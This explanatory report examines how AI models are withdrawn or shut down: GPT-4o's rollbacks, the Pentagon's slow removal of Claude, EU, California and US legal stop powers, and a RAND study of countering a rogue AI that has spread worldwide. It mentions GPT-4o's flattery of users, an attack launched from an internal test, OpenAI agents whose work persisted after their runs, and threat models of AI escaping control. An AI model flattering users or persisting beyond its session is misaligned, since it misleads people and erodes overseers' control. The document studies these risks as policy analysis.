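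Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would avoid having to take a model back from customers, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company committed to stopping if the other did.

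## Withdrawals that met dependence: GPT-4o and Claude in the US military

OpenAI could pause its training in 2026 without taking anything away from its customers. Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder. Dependency lock-in occurs when users or institutions rely on a system so much that removing it causes more disruption than its operator or buyer will accept. People can still turn the system off, but they are unwilling to, or they soon turn it back on.

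In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, but the military reportedly kept using it in a war.

### How dependence raises the cost of leaving

Suppose an office starts using a model to summarize reports, which saves 100 hours of work a day. The staff still remember the old way and could return to it in two days, so the office would lose about 200 hours of work if the model were removed.

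A year later more departments use the model, and it saves 1,000 hours a day. The office has let its old software license lapse. Some of the people who used to write the summaries have left, and their successors have only ever checked the model's work. Other programs now expect summaries in the model's format. Finding and installing a replacement would take 60 days. The cost of removal is roughly

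daily benefit × days until a replacement works

which is now 60,000 hours. Use has grown tenfold, but the cost of removal has grown 300-fold because the alternatives have decayed in the meantime. Switching the model off still takes a second.

This changes how much evidence the office needs before removing the model. Suppose a hidden fault in the model would do harm equivalent to a million hours of work. At the start, removal was worthwhile if the chance of such a fault was above 0.02%, but after a year the chance has to be above 6%. If outsiders would bear nine-tenths of the harm, the office has a selfish reason to keep the model until the chance reaches 60%. A warning that would have led the office to remove the model in the first week may have no effect a year later, which is the slow kind of gap that Collingridge described.

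### GPT-4o: a rollback, a reversal and a retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, or a version of it, three times.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI removed | An update three days old | The model, from ChatGPT | The model, from ChatGPT |
| Who lost it | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Most ChatGPT users | Paying users who still chose it, about 0.1% of all users on a given day |
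| Notice | None | Almost none | 15 days |
| Reason | The update flattered users | GPT-5 was meant to replace older models | Few people still used it |
| Result | Rollback finished in about a day | Restored to paying users within five days | Not reversed |

The April update made GPT-4o too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April. By 29 April, it had completed the rollback for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

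This rollback was easy because OpenAI still had the previous version, which people had been using until a few days earlier. Hardly anyone could have built a habit or a product around the update in three days, and many users had complained about it. The rollback could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already acted on.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several models from ChatGPT's menu so that people would no longer have to choose between them. One was GPT-4o, which had been available for almost 15 months. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month plan could keep using it. By 12 August it was available again to all paying users, but free users did not get it back.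 Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

Users still wanted GPT-4o even though its replacement came from the same company, in the same app and at the same price, and OpenAI considered it a better model. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and had not declared it dangerous, so its decision to bring the model back does not show that it would have restored one it thought was causing serious harm.

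On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models let people adjust the tone of replies. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The withdrawal was still only partial, because developers could use versions of the model through the API.

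The 0.1% figure understates the remaining dependence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still have been several hundred thousand people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o by then, so if one user in 20 paid, about 2% of those who could choose it did so on a given day.

OpenAI had nevertheless made removing GPT-4o much less disruptive in the six months since August. New users started with GPT-5 or its successors, and existing users had time to move their work. OpenAI did this by leaving the model running, which would have been a poor choice if it had been doing serious harm.

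GPT-4o also shows how lock-in can involve wrong-way risk, where the trait that gives a developer a reason to withdraw a model also makes it harder to withdraw. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of a flattering model, and people who rely on such a model emotionally are likely to be the most upset when it disappears.

### The order to stop using Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Under a July 2025 contract, it became the first frontier model approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The military used a version called Claude Gov, which it got through other companies. One was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System analyzes classified data and helps commanders choose and rank targets.

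That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In February, two weeks before the order, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that if the government cut ties, there would "have to be an orderly replacement".

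The text of Trump's order appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was not helpful during that time. About an hour later, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He barred military contractors from doing any business with it, but said Anthropic would continue to serve the military for up to six months "to allow for a seamless transition". In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's technology removed from all of the department's systems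 within 180 days, by about the start of September.

The government was therefore demanding continued service from a supplier it had just called a danger to national security. Days earlier, Hegseth had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The California court saw these demands as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Dependence could also partly explain them, because an institution can distrust a supplier and still need it.

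### What stayed in use

Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used the models.

The military's most important use continued. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed a CBS News report that the Pentagon had used Claude in recent operations in the Iran war. McNamee, writing for Capital Brief, reported that sources had told *The Washington Post* the military would keep using Claude within Maven until a replacement was ready. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products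 used in those operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the transition of classified systems was about 90% complete. He said the Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

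| Where | Progress in removing Claude | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Access blocked | 0 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Access suspended | 4 |
| Treasury | Models removed | About 7 |
| Military operations in Iran | Transition not yet begun | 18 |
| Pentagon's classified systems | About 90% moved | 195 |
| Pentagon's classified systems | Completion expected | 215 |

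### The two sides in court

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. He also said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the company would keep its software working. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court. It accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

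Anthropic replied that its two restrictions concerned broad areas of use rather than decisions in the field. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Similar restrictions had been in place while the Pentagon gave the company a high-level security clearance and praised its product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic saw the designation as punishment for its public statements.

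Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the order and one of the designations on 26 March, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models running on military systems. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so her rulings did not require it to keep Claude.

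In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion in detail. The majority held that this law covers the risk that a supplier will manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the supplier's motives. It reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to alter an installed model but shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use models "trapped in amber". The judges found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

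The two rulings can stand together because the laws define the risk differently. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude for now. Civilian agencies could still get it at $1 per user until at least 31 October under a government-wide deal (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

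The undisputed facts matter more than the outcome to anyone relying on a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic could not shut down Claude once it was running on the military's systems. It could not see the prompts or the risk scores that a monitor assigned to them. If it had discovered a serious fault in Claude Gov, it could only have warned the Pentagon and offered a new model. Although the weights were not public, Anthropic was no more able to withdraw these copies than if they had been.

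O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to let a developer withdraw its model, but the Pentagon saw the possibility that a supplier might stop its software as a risk to guard against. This is a reasonable worry for an army in combat, and a hospital or power company could share it. A buyer with enough bargaining power may therefore insist on a contract that bars the developer from withdrawing the model, which leaves only the buyer able to stop it.

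### What a seven-month phase-out measures

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February and Trump gave the order the next day, but the military expected to need about seven months to comply, roughly a month longer than either deadline allowed. The litigation may explain some of the delay, since the March injunction suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. But the designation under the other law remained in force throughout, and the Pentagon never stopped looking for replacements.

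The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude while keeping its operations going. It could probably have cut off access within hours, as civilian agencies did, if it had been willing to lose the work Claude was doing. Maven was presumably of some use without Claude, since an officer told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude within it.

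If someone had found in early March that Claude was misreading a certain kind of intelligence report, commanders could have stopped using it and worked more slowly in the middle of a war, or kept using it and tried to catch the errors. Both options were bad, and no other would have been ready for weeks. A fault that leads to a wrong target does its harm in minutes, so a replacement that arrives in the summer would come too late to prevent it.

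Nobody had to decide under those conditions. Officials regarded Claude as useful, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before the order. They might have moved faster if the model itself had been failing. The figures on progress also come from Michael, who had argued for the removal and had an interest in showing that it went well. He said the transition had "been great" and that personnel using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

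### A rule for deployments that nobody can safely stop

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, based at the University of Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere, proposed a rule that addresses this situation. They studied AI coding agents used inside a company that develops them. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This includes cases where a stop works, but too late.

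The rule comes from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers in other industries use to find dangers that arise even when no part has broken. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that would be unacceptable, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can give which commands and what information comes back to them.
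3. For each command, ask what happens if someone fails to give it, gives it when it is not needed, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each of those errors could come about.

One of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list is a deployment whose dependencies "prevent safe rollback or shutdown". They turn each hazard into requirements by stating its opposite. For this hazard, the operator must not let such dependencies develop. If they develop anyway, the operator must detect them and restore the ability to roll back or shut down before the AI continues with any action that matters for safety. If they have already caused harm, the operator must shut the AI down by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its passwords, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

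The fourth step identifies non-technical ways a stop can fail. In one, a person knows the safe action but would face organizational or personal consequences for taking it. In another, the person identifies the problem correctly, but approval takes so long that the command arrives too late. Lock-in makes both failures more likely.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two other methods, one of which checks a written plan for missing responsibilities. They applied it to a description of a typical AI company they had assembled from developers' safety policies, reports and the law. They found a named role with the authority to expand a deployment before a full audit, but no named role responsible for pausing or restricting one. A company may have assigned that responsibility without saying so publicly.

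The other method is to examine how ordinary changes combine over time. For example, staff grant exceptions to permissions, and the number of changes to review grows while the number of reviewers does not. Each decision is sensible by itself, but together they remove the safety margin. Dependence on a model can build up in the same way, without anyone deciding that it should.

These methods identify what could go wrong but do not estimate how likely it is. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, did not rank the hazards, and acknowledge that other analysts might have listed different ones. The rule about rollback follows from the definition of the hazard. They did not test the rule or compare its benefits with what would be lost by stopping a useful system.

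### The rule applied to GPT-4o and Claude

Carlucci and colleagues wrote their rule for AI companies' internal agents, so applying it to customers goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI met the rule in April 2025, when it had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready and restored that version in about a day.

The August case is less clear. No technical dependency prevented OpenAI from shutting GPT-4o off, and it did so. If the rule covers only technical and operational obstacles, OpenAI did not break it. But a company that reverses a shutdown within days because customers object has lost some of its practical ability to withdraw the model. On this broader reading, OpenAI would have had to limit GPT-4o's riskiest uses, such as long conversations with people in distress, until it could retire the model permanently. It could have left low-risk uses, such as help with a short story, unrestricted.

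Claude's use in Maven violated the rule much more clearly. The military could not remove the model without disrupting operations, and helping to choose targets plainly matters for safety. Under the rule, Claude would have had to stop that work until the Pentagon had a fallback, but the Pentagon thought it could not safely stop it. Once lock-in is complete, following the rule causes the same disruption that everyone is trying to avoid.

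The rule is far more useful before a deployment. The Pentagon could have required a tested substitute, or a rehearsed way of working without AI, before any operation depended on Claude. It could also have applied the rule to one function at a time, pausing those it could spare while it prepared replacements for the rest. For either approach, it would have needed to know where it depended on the model. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on 2 March, three days after the order.

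The rule is also written as if one organization controls the whole deployment. Anthropic understood Claude but couldn't shut it down. The Pentagon could, but it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model. Each would have needed the other's help to meet the requirement.

### Whether switching suppliers is easy

Someone might object that lock-in is a minor problem for AI because leading models do similar things and all take instructions in plain language. A customer unhappy with one can send the same requests to another.

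Several civilian agencies dropped Claude in a week or less. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model within weeks, despite having a contract with Anthropic worth millions of dollars a year. Even Maven, with its classified data and wartime users, had moved by the summer, if Michael's account is right. Seven months is quick for military software. Kahn, an expert quoted in Scientific American, said that merely installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

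But replacing a chatbot takes more than blocking it. The civilian agencies' records show when they cut off access, but mostly not whether the work continued as well as before. When a model is part of a larger system, engineers have to remove each connection to it separately, and its replacement has to pass security reviews before it handles classified data. Trade groups representing government contractors told the California court that the order had thrown their members' work "into disarray" and that some members would have to re-engineer their products.

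Users also have to adjust to a new model. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, as Scientific American pointed out, and military staff had spent months learning Claude's. A user who has learned when to distrust one model may trust its successor in the wrong places. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem with automatic safeguards: when a company replaces a model, the system's behavior changes overnight, but the monitors are still set up for the old model. A rushed switch can therefore remove a known fault and introduce new ones.

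Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. It has since adopted several. In the office example, a second model that staff had already tested and could bring into service in three days would reduce the hours lost to removal from 60,000 to 3,000. The office could then justify removing the first model at a 0.3% chance of a serious fault instead of waiting for 6%. To stay ready, it would have to test new versions of both models and give staff practice with each every year. The second model would also have to be free of the first one's fault. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery partly to training on users' approval, and other developers also train their models on people's preferences, so a replacement could have the same fault.

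## Legal powers to stop or recall a model in the EU, California and elsewhere

If a developer can't or won't withdraw a model, a law can help by letting an official order a stop or by requiring developers to keep the means to carry one out. Its effect depends on who can give the order, what evidence they need, how fast they can act and which copies of the model the order covers.

The European Union already has the power to stop or recall general-purpose AI models. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Several bills are pending in the US Congress.

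### Withdrawal and recall in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law. Under Article 3, withdrawing an AI system means trying to stop its further supply. Recalling it means trying to get it back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Deployers are people or organizations that use the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

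Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so under a literal reading a company could carry out a recall without getting a single copy back. The definition of recall also leaves out people who run a system at home as a hobby.

The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that a human overseer can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. If the provider (the company that supplies the system) has reason to think the system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

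Neither article applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Whether they apply also depends on what a system is used for, so Article 14 does not require a stop button for a general-purpose model just because it has dangerous hacking skills.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

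A separate provision for models, the European Commission's *Article 93*, says the Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Publishing weights for free does not avoid this power, because the Act's definition of supply covers commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The definition is included in Springlex's annotated copy of the law, *Article 93 Power to request measures*.

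The order of the articles in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* suggests how a case would normally proceed:

1. A panel of independent scientists warns the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about a specific risk.
2. The Commission requests documents and other information from the provider.
3. If the documents are not enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it tests the model through an API or asks for deeper access, such as the source code.
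4. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, *Article 93* lets the Commission make that commitment binding and close the case.
5. The Commission requests a measure. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may be able to skip some of these steps. Under Article 93, it must evaluate a model before requesting that a provider reduce a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation. A provider could challenge that reading in court. Providers also have procedural rights, which the Act takes from a 2019 EU regulation on product checks, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the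 authorities can act without waiting for a response in urgent cases.

The European Commission has had the power to request the withdrawal or recall of a model only since 2 August 2026, and no such request appears to have become public. It is therefore unclear how long the procedure would take or what a court would accept as a recall.

### What recall could mean for downloaded weights

If a provider were asked to recall a model whose weights had already been downloaded, it could do little more than delete its download page, send takedown notices and tell known business users to stop running the model or switch to a safer one. These steps might well count as a recall under the Act's definition, because they aim to take the model out of use.

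Ordinary product recalls work partly because owners want to cooperate. Someone whose car has faulty brakes is in danger and will usually bring it in for a free repair. A model that helps people break into computers mainly endangers others, and a criminal who has downloaded it wants it for that reason. Law-abiding companies would probably answer a recall notice, but the people most likely to cause harm would ignore it, which makes this a case of wrong-way risk.

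Business users would also need a way to comply with a recall. A hospital that had built its software on the recalled model would face the problem the Pentagon had with Claude, and might ask for months to replace the model.

### California's vetoed shutdown requirement

California's bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and altered versions that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further), according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. The law blog Inside Global Tech summarized the bill as requiring developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model.

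The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. A developer that had published its weights could therefore comply by being able to switch off its own servers, even if other people were running copies. Developers also had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. This gave them a reason to plan fallbacks for customers running such infrastructure, but they still had to build the ability to shut the model down.

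Under California's SB 1047, no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction if a developer had failed to take reasonable care, even before any harm occurred, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to the California State Assembly. That would have allowed a stop without the developer's cooperation, but only while the model was still running on a cluster covered by the bill.

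Supporters of open models objected to the shutdown requirement. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on open models for fear that someone could switch them off. The bill's defenders could reply that its definition of a shutdown covered only copies the developer controlled, which excluded a programmer's private copy.

Open-model developers had a stronger objection to the rules on responsibility. If someone fine-tuned a published model for less than $10 million, the original developer remained responsible for the result, even though it could not shut that version down. Defenders pointed out that the duty was to take reasonable care. The attorney general could seek fines only if a developer breached that duty and the breach caused or materially enabled a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing more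 than $500 million in damage.

This addresses the fear of being punished for every misuse, but part of the objection remains. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. For a sufficiently dangerous model, reasonable care might have meant never publishing the weights. That might be the right result, but it would have restricted open developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

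### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed a much narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It kept SB 1047's written safety plans and whistleblower protections but dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A version of the bill from the summer of 2025 would have made developers disclose whether they had that ability. The California State Assembly's analysis called this "a disclosure requirement only".

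As enacted, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't give anyone the power to order a developer to stop a model. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

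The incidents of 2026 have revived interest in stronger legal powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California announced proposals in November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs.

### Two ways for the US government to block a model

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the Commerce Department first convinced a federal court. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model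 escaping its developer's control.

The main rival bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), used these same figures when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Coverage such as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) emphasized the figures, but the bills differ more in who makes the first decision.

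| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When the developer can object | Before the order, in court | After the order, if the danger is too urgent for advance notice |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the department and can certify themselves | Need a license from the department |
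| Evaluators' deadline to report an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overrides some | Overrides some |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that the risk was imminent, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the block, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings.

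A court could review a final order, but it could not suspend a provisional one unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore stop a company's main product for about six weeks before any judge considered the evidence. The Commerce Department would also run the hearing on its own order. Anthropic has particular reason to want a court involved first, since a judge ruled in August that the government unlawfully retaliated against it.

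US judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, so getting a court's approval need not take weeks. But the department would first have to gather enough evidence to persuade a judge, and it may have little evidence about a newly discovered ability.

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. They also criticized its rules for evaluators. Stanciuc quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warning that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft also seemed weaker than Anthropic's June proposal. Quartz (2026) reported at the time that the company wanted the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The October draft keeps that authority but makes it harder to use. Anthropic has told lawmakers it will rewrite the passage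 on state laws.

### Which copies a federal order would reach

The FRONTIER Act deals with modified models more thoroughly than the other laws. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would extend to fine-tuned or compressed versions of the blocked model and to versions merged with another model, so a developer could not get around it by making a small change and renaming the model. The order would also cover new models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs.

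However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier, or an independent hosting company that had taken its own copy, would not obviously be acting together with the developer.

The Act also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

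operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 320 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, on 30 trillion tokens. If the model uses all its parameters for each token, that takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over half the threshold. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the figure, while later training raises it. A model that is dangerous for its size could therefore fall outside the Act. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, so its rules would probably cover this model if it used all its parameters.

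The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the Secretary could not have used this power to stop the military's use of Claude on the ground that a lawful operation was too dangerous.

### Later bills in Congress

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November, which now covers the risk of AI systems building more powerful successors and no longer overrides stronger state laws. By 4 December Congress had two further proposals, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model.

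Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closest to SB 1047. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

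None of these bills is law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may help the bills pass, though the FRONTIER Act began with sponsors from both parties.

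### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the proposal covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

Export controls normally let a government decide who gets a technology, but they are not designed to stop a product already in use. If the final rules keep the exemption, China could delay a Chinese company's open release by withholding a license, but the controls would no longer apply once the weights were public. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, so officials might have less time or reason to intervene before a release.

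### A dangerous ability found on day 0

Suppose an American company has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On day 0, outside researchers show that the model can shut down hospital networks without human help. People have already downloaded the weights 20,000 times and are still downloading them 1,000 times a day. The developer's service handles 40% of the model's use, independent hosting companies handle 50%, and private computers handle 10%.

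The table shows what each law could do if the developer did not act voluntarily. It treats SB 1047 and the federal proposals as if they were in force.

| Law | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information requests; possibly an urgent withdrawal request | Withdrawal request, after the provider's ten working days to respond | Recall request and possible fines |
| SB 1047 | Attorney general can ask a court for an injunction | Possible order to shut down the developer's copies | The same, plus possible fines if harm has occurred |
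| SB 53 | No power to stop the model | No power to stop the model | Possible fines for breaking the developer's published safety plan |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Provisional order takes effect | Provisional order still in force | Final order, renewed once |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department petitions a court | Possible court order | Possible court order, perhaps under appeal |

The FRONTIER Act would be the most dependable of these on day 1. If the developer received an order that day and asked for a hearing at the last moment, the Secretary would have until day 41 to decide and until day 46 to issue a final order. An order issued on day 46 would last until day 136, and one renewal would extend it to day 226. The model would still be blocked on day 180 if the Secretary had renewed the order after finding, on fresh evidence, that the risk remained imminent.

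The order would end the 40% of use that ran through the developer's service. If the independent hosting companies also agreed to stop, it would indirectly end 90% of use. An EU withdrawal could have a similar effect in Europe, but the developer could keep serving customers elsewhere.

Acting sooner would also limit the number of copies. If the developer deleted its download page on day 1, people would already have downloaded the model 21,000 times, compared with 50,000 times by day 30 and 200,000 times by day 180. Deleting the page on day 1 would therefore prevent almost 90% of the downloads expected by day 180, as long as nobody else put the files online, but it would not remove the 21,000 copies already downloaded.

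If the developer were Chinese, the draft export controls would have no effect on any of these dates because the weights were already public. A US order could also be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the United States, although American hosting companies could still stop offering the model.

If the researchers had tested the model before publication, an approval rule like the one in the MONITOR Act would have let the government refuse permission to publish while the developer still held every copy.

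## Measures of last resort, and proposals to build a halt in advance

A legal order to halt an AI works only if the people who control the computers it runs on can obey it. If the AI has copied itself onto machines all over the world, and their owners either don't know it is there or can't remove it, a government would have nobody who could carry out the order.

No AI is known to have done this, including the OpenAI agents whose work persisted after their runs ended in 2026. But researchers have begun to study what governments could do if it happened.

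### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, covers only the most extreme case, in which an AI outside human control is spreading worldwide and is about to threaten humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer chose three options that might work globally and the United States could perhaps carry out alone at short notice. He left out cutting the power to particular data centers because that works only locally.

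The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space, and the pulses would damage electronics and power lines on the ground. Nobody knows how much of the world's computing this would disable. One warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. Ordinary buildings also weaken the pulse, and large data centers may be especially well shielded.

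The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people need as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived through backups or shielded robots, people would have destroyed the computers and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer thought the conditions for success might be extremely unlikely to all hold, and concluded that the pulse may not be a viable option.

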